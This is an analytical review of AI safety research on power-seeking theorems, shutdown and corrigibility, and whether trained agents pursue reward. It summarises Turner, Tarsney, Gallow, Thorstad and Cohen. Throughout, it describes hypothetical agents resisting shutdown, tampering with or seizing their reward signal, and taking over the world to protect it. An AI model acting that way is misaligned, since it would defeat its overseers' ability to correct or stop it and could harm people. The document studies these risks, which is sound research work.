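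Thorstad is right that these are extra assumptions, but his alternative also depends on some. A request changes the agent's mind only if the agent cares about what people want or learns from what they say. Carey's faulty robot received the command but had no reason to obey it. Dogs have also been bred for thousands of years to live with people, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about how an agent would behave if its objective contained a mistake.

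Other researchers have tried to write the safeguard terms. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a version of Garber and colleagues' game and adds separate utilities for safety, including a penalty for any first move that permanently removes future options. It proves that a small set of such utilities is enough to make the agent corrigible in that game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to convert a goal into one under which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and neither prevents nor causes the press. These results support LeCun's view that designers can include brakes, at least in theory, but suggest that doing so takes more work than he implied.

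Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad examines a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents in small grid worlds to collect coins efficiently in whatever time they have, without favouring longer or shorter runs. In one grid, the game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to extend it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button so that it can collect more coins, while the indifferent agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one. It does so however many coins the extra time would bring, so there is no limit to how many more coins an ordinary agent could collect. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Whether it is acceptable depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown.

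## Do most goals make power worth seeking?

When Zador called the killer coffee robot an unnatural solution, he was making a claim about how common such solutions are, which one MDP with one goal can't test. The instrumental convergence thesis is also about frequency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain means would help an agent achieve "a wide range of final goals" in "a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Turning this into a theorem requires specifying which goals are in the range and how to count them.

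Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made an early attempt to answer this question with a formal model in 2016. As Tarsney explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), their model divides the world into regions, and the agent decides how to spread its resources over them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and what new resources the agent gains, so the conclusions apply only to worlds with rules of that kind.

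Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, came to the question through experiments with simulated robots. He penalised the robots for changing their ability to achieve randomly generated goals, and found that this also stopped them from doing damage nobody had told them to avoid, such as pushing a box permanently into a corner. He told the podcast AXRP that he had no formal explanation for this, and that he wrote his next paper to find out what about the structure of the world explains it.

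### A dead end and a hub

Suppose an agent must choose between a dead end, such as being shut down, where it stays forever, and a hub. From the hub, it can move to any one of three end states, where it also stays forever. Assume that only where the agent ends up matters, so it doesn't mind the extra step. Its goal then amounts to four rewards, one for the dead end and one for each of the three end states.

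If we know nothing about the goal, we might draw all four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four places is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of them are beyond the hub, so going to the hub is optimal with probability 3/4.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in a state *s* as the average value it could achieve from there:

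$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *V*\* is the return the agent gets if it starts in *s* and follows the best policy for the reward function *R*. The 𝔼 averages over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that reward. The fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

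### Counting goals by swapping rewards

Assuming independent draws is only one way to model what agents want. To avoid relying on that assumption, Turner and colleagues start from any reward function and consider every version of it made by shuffling its rewards among the states.

Four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, and the dead end has the highest reward in six of them. In any of these six, swapping the dead end's reward with that of an end state beyond the hub makes going to the hub optimal. Each of the six arrangements allows three such swaps, and no two swaps give the same result, so 18 of the 24 arrangements favour the hub.

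Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the shuffled versions. They prove only that the choice with more options gets at least half of the votes that aren't ties, whichever reward function one starts from. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the margin grows with the number of options. If one choice leads to 500 times as many outcomes as another, it is better for at least 500 times as many of the shuffled versions.

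The theorem assumes a finite MDP whose state the agent can fully observe, and an agent that follows an optimal policy for a reward that depends only on the state. The agent must maximise its average reward over an unlimited future, which is the formal version of caring only about the end state. Of the two choices being compared, one must lead to a set of end states (or repeating cycles of states) that includes a relabelled copy of the set the other leads to. Neither set may overlap with what the agent could reach in other ways.

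Models often represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so the theorem implies that most shuffled reward functions favour avoiding it. In an example from Turner and colleagues, Pac-Man is about to run into a ghost on his left. Going left ends the game at once, while the other directions leave thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to stay alive at first, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score. An agent may still enter states where it could stop. For example, a robot will tend not to idle forever at one particular spot in a room, but it may well pass through it.

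Turner and colleagues have another theorem for agents that discount the future. Its condition is stricter because the futures have to match step by step. The hub doesn't meet this condition, since the agent spends a step there. If the hub also has a reward, and all five rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that going to the hub is optimal is 1/2 + γ/4. That is 72.5% when γ = 0.9, but only 50% when γ = 0 and only the next state's reward counts.

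Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents don't always seek power, so the result is not a tautology. In their counterexample, one route leads to three end states, and another leads more directly to two of the same three. With uniformly distributed rewards and almost no discounting, the first route offers more power (3/4 against 2/3). But an agent that prefers either of the two shared end states will take the direct route, so the route with more power is optimal only a third of the time.

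### A distribution that reverses the answer

Now suppose designers want the agent to accept the dead end. They assign the dead end a reward between 0.9 and 1 and every other state a reward between 0 and 0.5. The dead end is then always optimal. It even has more power by the formal definition, because its average reward is 0.95, while the best of the three other end states averages 0.375.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. The designers' distribution singles out one of the four places for a high reward, and shuffling it produces three others that each favor a place beyond the hub. Three of the four versions therefore still favor going to the hub. But the theorem counts each version equally, and designers who succeed will always produce the one that doesn't. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to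 specify a good reward function.

If a fraction *q* of agents have the goal their designers intended and the rest have independently drawn rewards, an agent goes to the hub with probability 0.75(1 − *q*). The designers therefore need to succeed one third of the time to bring this probability down to 50%. With a thousand end states beyond the hub instead of three, they would need to succeed about half the time. The effect of adding end states is limited because they make going to the hub almost certain to be optimal for agents with random rewards, but don't make it optimal for agents with the intended goal.

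### Decision-makers that don't optimise

Real systems rarely find optimal policies, so Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a property they call retargetability. A decision procedure takes settings, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from a small set of outcomes to a larger one if, whenever it chooses from the small set, shuffling the settings makes it choose from the larger set instead. If there are *n* such shuffles and they never produce the same settings twice, at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one.

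The main illustration is a Pac-Man who can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. For each decision rule, the table shows how many of the six assignments make survival more likely and how many make death more likely.

| Decision rule | Survival likelier | Tie | Death likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
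| Choose the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random, strongly favouring high utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose any outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always die | 0 | 0 | 6 |

All the rules except the last are retargetable. The result is very general, but judging by the table, "seeking power" seems to overstate it. The agent that wants the lowest utility survives in as many cases as the one that wants the highest. The agent that ignores utility has a two-in-three chance of surviving in every case, so on average it survives just as often. This happens because there are two ways to survive and only one way to die, whether or not survival is useful for anything.

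The answer also depends on which rewards we shuffle. The player in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible actions. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If we shuffle rewards attached to the actions themselves, the versions in which another action is best, and the player dies, outnumber those in which climbing down is best by four to one. When the rewards are instead attached to what happens later, climbing down is best in most versions, because a living player can reach far more of the game. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over final outcomes both more worrying and more useful in practice.

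Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms will tend to be more retargetable. DQN, an early algorithm, explored too little to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward could train it to leave. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key there has a higher reward than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it go and get the sword. Developers want algorithms that they can point at many different tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that in capable enough algorithms, the same flexibility will produce agents that seek power for most settings of the reward. They add that this isn't a proof, and that a robot with the right goals may be justified in preventing its own deactivation.

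### Goals that fit the training data

Training makes an agent more likely to have some goals than others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for this by considering only the training-compatible goal set, which contains the reward functions under which everything the agent did in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's experience. An agent that had learned the second goal ran past the coin when testers moved it.

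They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It can't reach anything it saw in training from there, so shuffling the rewards of the states ahead doesn't change how well a goal fits the training data. If the agent can keep returning to *n* suitable states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties. With three such states this is 3/4, as in the hub example.

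A state is "suitable" if the agent's discounted visits to it can add up to more than one. If the agent arrives on its second step and then stays, γ has to be above 0.5. This matters because shutdown in their model gives its reward only once, whereas the dead end in the hub example gives its reward forever. Shutdown's reward therefore has to be much higher than that of other states for shutting down to be optimal, which makes the case for survival easier.

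Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, which training selects uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. They also assume that states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, γ is high, and the new situation is completely cut off from the training states. The result depends mostly on this last assumption, which guarantees that training gives no information about how the agent values the states ahead. This restores the uncertainty that the training-compatible set was supposed to reduce. If an agent had often been shut down in training and learned to accept it, we couldn't tell from the theorem whether it would still accept shutdown in the new situation.

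### How far the mathematics generalises

Neither Tarsney nor the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the proofs. Tarsney objects that they cover too little, because they assume that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards in a particular kind of environment. He works with finite decision trees instead and lets the agent have any utility function over final outcomes. From each position in a tree, the agent can bring about a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

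His "random agent" maximises expected utility, and we know almost nothing about its goals. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes. He then compares four ways in which position A might give an agent more power than position B.

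| Position A gives more power because | How likely a random agent is to choose A |
|---|---|
| it offers all of B's lotteries and some others | More likely than B |
| it expands B's set of lotteries in every direction | Certain (probability 1) |
| it offers all of B's lotteries and some others, after relabelling outcomes | At least as likely as B |
| it expands B's set in every direction, after relabelling outcomes | More likely than B |

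The hub has more power than the dead end in the third sense, because relabelling the dead end as one of the hub's end states makes the dead end's only outcome available from the hub.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents do. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes equally and dislikes the fourth does better by ruling out the bad one, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome does better by making that one more probable, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. The position a random agent is likely to choose therefore depends on which kind of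 agent is more common, and we can't determine that if we know nothing about agents' goals.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would be better off in any other position. Tarsney concludes that convergence should be a good predictor for an AI with a real chance of near-absolute power, and a poor one for an AI among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other attractive options.

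Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reaches a more sceptical conclusion by a similar method. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires, and asks whether she is more likely to choose a given option than she would be by chance. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving her desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such.

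Tarsney sees a stronger case for agents seeking survival. He argues that a dead agent can't act, so it faces only one lottery over outcomes, and a living agent could get roughly the same lottery by staying idle. Survival would then never be worse than death. But this assumes that surviving requires no sacrifice and that others react to an idle agent as they would to a dead one. The coffee robot could survive only by accepting a penalty, a delay or the risk of a fight. Gallow grants that a bias towards later choices may coincide with survival in particular decisions, as it does in the hub example.

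### What "power" leaves out

Other critics accept the theorems but deny that they are about power in the sense that worries people. Gallow points out that if power means being able to pursue your ends without drawbacks, then it is useful by definition, but so are birthday candles that come without drawbacks. If power means having more options, it isn't always useful, because more options take longer to consider and having them may make others resentful.

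Tarsney replies that even his simplest results imply that an agent can be willing to take real risks for power. Suppose an agent values its present position at 0.5 and a more powerful one at 0.8, but trying to reach the more powerful one may lead to a disaster it values at 0. The agent will try if the chance of disaster is below 37.5%. A random agent will almost certainly accept some risk if the new position expands its options in every direction, but how much risk depends on numbers that the theorems don't provide.

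Power can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would keep you waiting. The theorems of Turner and colleagues are about what an agent chooses, so they don't rest on confusing usefulness with worth pursuing. But shuffling the rewards makes an agent no more likely to find drawbacks in the route to power than in the alternative. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support conclusions about danger.

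The formal definition also assumes that the agent knows the best policy. By that standard, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning number. Turner and colleagues discuss an alternative that uses the best policy the agent knows about. Under that definition, an agent may have more power on a path to two easily found end states than on a path to three, if finding two of those three requires one exact action out of an astronomical number.

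Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how any of this leads to humans losing control. Power in these theorems is the ability to achieve one's own goals, whatever they are, and an agent could want it to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Supporting predictions of catastrophe would require showing that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone.

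Tarsney illustrates the problem with a group of friends ordering pizza. They all want the same toppings, and each would accept anyone else's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way, as in the coffee model, where the robot and the human disagree about whether the robot should keep running. Even then, an agent may not want power enough to destroy its rivals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such an agent to a state that seeks power but cares at least a little about the people in other states.

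### Must a rational agent keep its goal?

The power-seeking theorems assume that the agent's goal stays fixed while it acts. Instrumental convergence is also supposed to keep it fixed, since Omohundro and Bostrom both expected agents to protect their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals. It requires them to take the necessary means to the goals they have. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it doesn't violate this requirement.

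In a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a reader objected that AIs may well judge the whole future by their present values, as humans roughly do. The realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues does this, and it keeps its goal. Their hedonistic agent, which is no less rational, judges the future by its future values and gives up its goal.

Southan, Ward and Semler have a point against the claim that rationality alone makes an agent preserve its goals. But their argument doesn't show that AIs won't preserve their goals, because developers may build agents that evaluate the future by their present values. Gallow's finding that Sia is biased towards preserving her desires also suggests that agents that plan by what they want now tend to preserve their goals.

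### Which goals are likely?

The strongest objection to the practical conclusion is that nobody will draw an AI's goals at random. Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument, but thinks it fair to suspect that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular goal.

Thorstad argues that we learn little about a particular agent by counting shuffled goals. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing, blackmailing or murdering her, and scores the four outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. A crime is the best choice in 18 of the 24 ways to arrange those scores, just as 18 favour the hub. But his behaviour depends on how he came to have his values, so he isn't lucky to have ended up law-abiding, and inventing more crimes wouldn't make him more dangerous.

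He also shows that a modeller can reverse the count by changing the states in the model. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If the dead end in the hub example becomes ten such states with independently drawn rewards, the best of the 13 end states is in Dreamland with probability 10/13, or 77%. Either most agents would choose to enter Dreamland, which makes the danger easy to fix, or a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. In the second case, the fact that shutdown is only one state no longer lets us assume that it is unattractive.

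The Dreamland example works only if the agent must enter Dreamland now or never. If it could enter later, going to the hub would keep all 13 end states available, and an agent that doesn't mind waiting would lose nothing by going there. But Thorstad's main point doesn't depend on this. The count treats states as separate whenever the modeller draws them separately, and the mathematics doesn't determine when an agent would care about the difference.

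Thorstad expects that a superintelligent agent with imperfect moral learning and imperfect training data would still reliably conclude that it is better to shut down than to disempower humanity. This assumes that an agent which learns what is right will also come to want it. But according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so an agent could learn what is right without coming to want it. Tarsney doesn't defend the orthogonality thesis or claim that real AIs will have anything like random goals, but he notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

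He also considers agents with a built-in aversion to seeking power, much like the safeguard penalty LeCun wanted for the coffee robot. If we know nothing about an agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, so the two should roughly balance out. But designers trying to create the aversion do know something about the agent, so the balance depends on how well they succeed. Turner later came to doubt how much his theorems reveal about the systems people actually train.

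Two papers from 2026 respond to the critics by changing what has to be shown. *The Veto Variable* derives an agent's incentive to avoid human override without using a distribution over goals, so Gallow's doubts about the distribution don't affect it. It concedes that the derivation gives only the incentive's direction, not its size, so the result is "an incentive, not a prediction". The coffee robot always had such an incentive, yet it often left the human alone. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* argues that the objections of Gallow and of Southan, Ward and Semler don't remove the safety concern but do "change the empirical burden". In the hub example, researchers would have to estimate *q*, the share of agents that come out of training with the goal their designers intended, and they can't do this by shuffling rewards.

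## Do trained networks pursue reward at all?

The theorems about wireheading and tampering apply to agents that pursue the objective a modeller has written down, which a trained network may not do. Two works disagree about how much this matters. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns from reward would try to take control of its reward signal. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that trained networks probably won't care much about reward.

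They agree about AIXI. Turner, who had already proved the power-seeking theorems, grants that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. But he calls this "not practically relevant to alignment" because, as far as he knows, no real system trained by reinforcement learning becomes AIXI, even in the limit.

### What training selects for and what a network aims at

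*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for better weights, but the network it produces may not be one. Similarly, a bottle cap doesn't search for anything, but it keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would.

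Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimiser, and the objective of that search the mesa-objective. The base objective is what the training algorithm uses to choose between networks, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good results in training.

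In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. As in CoinRun, two aims fit the training equally well: reaching doors and reaching red objects. We can add an agent that aims to raise the number in its reward counter, the aim assumed in arguments about wireheading.

| What the agent aims for | In training, where all doors are red | In a new maze with a blue door and other red objects |
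|---|---|---|
| Doors | Goes to the door | Goes to the door |
| Red things | Goes to the door | Goes to a red object |
| A high reward counter | Goes to the door | Goes to the door, or edits the counter if it can |

After training, the network's actions no longer depend on the base objective, so an agent that aims for red things will keep finding them competently. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children. They call this only an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny, though both sides of the later dispute rely on it. They also say the conditions under which training produces optimisers are very poorly understood.

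### The magic box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne use an example in which the designers have solved the problem of writing a good objective. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect its reward.

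In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses the agent could form about its reward: the distal hypothesis that it is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis that it is the number the camera sees. Both fit the agent's experience perfectly as long as nothing has come between the camera and the box.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal one predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it rejects the distal hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent which learns its goal from observations "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The designers send a high reward as a message that the world is in good shape, but the agent may conclude that sending the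 reward is what pleased them, and no observation can prove it wrong.

The designers could press a button to tell the agent that a reward obtained with the paper doesn't count. But the agent could then hypothesize that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks enough complications like this might make the proximal hypothesis too complex for the agent to take seriously, and would like someone to investigate.

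An agent that accepts the proximal hypothesis and cares about the distant future has a reason to control what the camera sees for as long as possible. Cohen expects it to take over the world first, as in the scenarios described earlier. It would then keep improving its defences against ever less likely threats, such as a comet, because each improvement slightly raises its expected reward, and this would use some of the energy people need to grow food. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a simpler version, in which an agent rewarded when its camera detects a smile glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens.

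### The six assumptions

This is an argument in prose with numbered assumptions, several of which include words like "likely" and "probably". In a follow-up essay that he entered for a prize, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen considered very advanced agents that plan far ahead and whose developers don't try to avoid the assumptions. He estimated how likely each assumption is to fail for a given share of these agents.

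| Assumption | Step it supports | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment | It thinks of the proximal hypothesis | 10% chance of failing for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | It tests the hypothesis if that is worthwhile | 40% chance of failing for at least 40% |
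| 3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis | It takes the hypothesis seriously | 25% chance of failing for at least 35% |
| 4. Testing costs little | The test is worthwhile | 30% chance of failing for at least 30% |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | Some plan would secure the reward signal | 15% chance of failing for at least 10% |
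| 6. The agent can beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win | It defeats the people who try to stop it | 5% chance of failing for at least 1% |

The second, third and fourth assumptions depend on one another. Suppose the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability *w*, would gain *g* per step by acting on it if it were true, and cares about the next *T* steps. A test that costs *c* is worthwhile roughly when

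$$w\,g\,T>c$$

Let *g* be 0.5 and *c* be 0.1. An agent that gives the proximal hypothesis a 1% chance will test it if it cares about the next thousand steps, because the expected gain is 5. If it cares only about the next five steps, it won't, because the expected gain is 0.025. An agent that gives the hypothesis one chance in a million won't test it in either case.

Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for a program that has only ever played chess, because the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one that involves planet Earth, a computer simulating the game, and a memory cell recording the result. But an agent that does useful work in the real world already has to model cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. Designers can also deliberately break some of the assumptions. A short planning horizon makes tests less worthwhile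 for the agent, and a sealed room like the one in Cohen's 2019 paper limits what it can achieve. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that avoids the second assumption by planning for the worst outcome it finds plausible.

His essay puts humanity's chance of surviving such systems at no more than 61%. Governments or other groups stopping dangerous AI account for 48 percentage points, and every developer being careful accounts for 3. The remaining 10 cover the possibility that every dangerously advanced agent run by less careful developers violates at least one assumption. Cohen says he chose figures that err towards survival, and he adds them as if the three possibilities were mutually exclusive, which also favours survival. But raising the 10% to 49% would bring the total to 100%, leaving no risk. The result depends heavily on whether the assumptions hold for real systems, which we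 can't learn from the formal agent.

### Reward as reinforcement

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He predicts that networks trained by deep reinforcement learning won't "intrinsically and primarily" value reward, though they may value it a little.

The reason is how training uses reward. REINFORCE, one of the algorithms he has in mind, changes a network's weights θ after each action by

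$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,G\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here π is the probability that the network takes action *a* in situation *s*, *G* is the return that followed, and α sets the size of the change. The formula makes the action more likely in that situation, and a higher return makes the change bigger. For example, suppose a cleaning robot has a single weight θ and picks up a piece of trash with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 50% when θ is 0. If α is 1 and the robot picks up the trash and gets a return of 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability rises to 62%, even though nothing inside the robot represents reward.

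Turner argues that reward strengthens whichever of a large network's many internal computations led to the rewarded behaviour. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the robot was probably processing information about trash and cans when it was rewarded, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with trash. The robot may later learn that pressing the button causes reward. But it has never made decisions in order to get reward, so Turner sees no reason for it to press the button.

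He allows for one way an agent could become a reward optimizer. If you go out for pizza because you expect it to activate your brain's reward circuitry, the pleasure strengthens that motive, and you come to care more about reward itself. If you go because you want to see your friends, the pleasure mostly strengthens other motives.

### Three reasons to expect reward optimizers anyway

Some learning algorithms are proven to converge on an optimal policy. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly updates its estimate of each state's value from the values of the states that can follow. Suppose an agent can get 100 points by tampering with its reward in a state ten steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, that adds about 35 points to the value of heading there now. Turner jokes that such an algorithm could force you to cross the world to take drugs. But the guarantee doesn't apply to real agents,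 because developers won't let them try every action at least once. An agent that did would soon destroy itself.

This is a good reply for an agent that improves only through its own trial and error. It works less well for an agent that plans with a learned model of the world, because it can predict a large reward somewhere it has never been.

Another reason to think trained networks pursue reward is that training selects networks that get a lot of it. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally. Turner's answer holds only while reward and its correlates occur together during training. If the grader sometimes gives high marks to bad work, a network that pursues high marks will score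 better than one that does good work, so training will favour the network that pursues marks.

Turner also uses instrumental convergence to argue against wireheading. Like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, a robot that values clean rooms and judges its future by its present values would leave the reward button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about the button instead. In a footnote, Turner quotes Quintin Pope as saying that the AI would probably still want to control the button, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. So an agent might seize its reward signal even if it doesn't care about reward.

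### Learning an unfamiliar game

In his follow-up essay, Cohen answers critics who had cited Turner's post. He asks them to imagine an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to find out what earns points, and then do that for the rest. Cohen argues that any policy that succeeds must consider different explanations of where reward comes from and choose actions that it expects to bring more reward. His critics replied that humans start with expectations about what counts as success in a game and update them as they play. Cohen thinks this describes the same strategy in different words.

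The writer Gwern Branwen, who argued with Turner online, gave an example of how training could produce such a policy. A network has to choose between a left and a right lever, only one of which pays out. If the network receives no input and the left lever pays, REINFORCE trains it to choose left, and it keeps choosing left even if the payouts switch after training ends. Now suppose the network has a memory and sees its past rewards, and the payouts switch often during training. If they switch again after training ends, it might choose the wrong lever about five times and then change to the other one, because REINFORCE has trained it to learn from reward without any change to its weights.

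This shows that a training algorithm that doesn't plan can produce a network that pursues reward. It doesn't show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the network's task is to choose the lever that gives reward, so it never has to choose between the task and the reward. The same is true of Cohen's game player as long as the only way to raise its score is to play well.

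Turner had partly anticipated the point. He wrote that if an agent trains on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, thinking about reward could help with all of them, while a task-specific skill gets reinforced only on its own task. But he added that this training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

### Humans and evolution as evidence

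Turner thinks that people learn their values partly through reinforcement and usually don't wirehead, because they come to care about other things, such as their dogs. Cohen objects that humans aren't pure reinforcement learners. Many people remember being attracted to others before they had any romantic or sexual experience that could have reinforced it. If genes build many of our goals directly into the brain, it isn't surprising that we don't wirehead, and our behaviour is weak evidence about an agent whose only source of goals is reward. Cohen adds that his critics' main evidence against such innate goals is that it seems hard for genes to specify them.

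Cohen has the better argument about humans, but he was wrong to say humans were the only relevant point in Turner's essay. The argument that training also selects for whatever accompanies reward doesn't depend on how people acquire their goals.

That argument cites evolution as a case where selecting for one thing produced creatures that want others. One such case refutes the claim that selection for reward must produce reward optimizers, but it doesn't show how often this will happen in AI training. Cohen gives two reasons to expect a difference on Hear This Idea: evolution is slow, and it can test a behaviour only in real organisms. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted us to them. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks, predict that the usual desires no longer lead to the most offspring, and adjust the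 policy in advance. Turner's correlates would then be less likely to survive, but only if developers use algorithms like this.

### Which algorithm, and what it searches for

Much of the argument between Turner and Gwern was about which algorithms the essay covered. While replying to Gwern, Turner realised he hadn't made this clear, and a note dated 18 September 2023 now states that the essay addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting". A model-free algorithm adjusts a policy directly from experience, without a model to predict the results of actions. Turner agreed that a system does optimise reward if most of its power comes from explicitly searching for plans with high reward, as AIXI does. He still thought the essay's lesson applied more widely than its analysis.

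Turner and Gwern continued to disagree about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go. It looks ahead through possible moves and uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Turner argued that the network might have learned to value something that tended to accompany winning, such as capturing pieces. Gwern replied that the deeper the program searches, the more it replaces these estimates with actual results, so the errors eventually disappear. Such programs are known for giving up pieces or territory when they are ahead, because a win earns the same reward whatever the margin.

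| System | How reward affects its choices | Does it pursue reward? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, or a search through every possible outcome of a game | It scores every plan by its reward | Yes, as both sides agree |
| AlphaZero | It looks ahead using learned estimates of reward | Disputed |
| Network trained with REINFORCE that can't see its rewards | Only through past changes to its weights | Not in the lever example, where it keeps its old habit |
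| Network trained with REINFORCE that sees its past rewards | Through its inputs as well | It follows reward to the other lever, but may not prefer reward to the task |

Gwern is right about a search without limits, but a program with a few seconds per move has to rely on its estimates. The disagreement also has little bearing on wireheading, because AlphaZero has no way to get the reward for a win without winning.

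*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* restates Turner's claim in a narrower form, which is that current reinforcement learning methods don't *necessarily* produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function. The network that keeps choosing the left lever is enough to establish this. Turner's original claim, that trained agents won't primarily value reward, is a prediction and needs more evidence.

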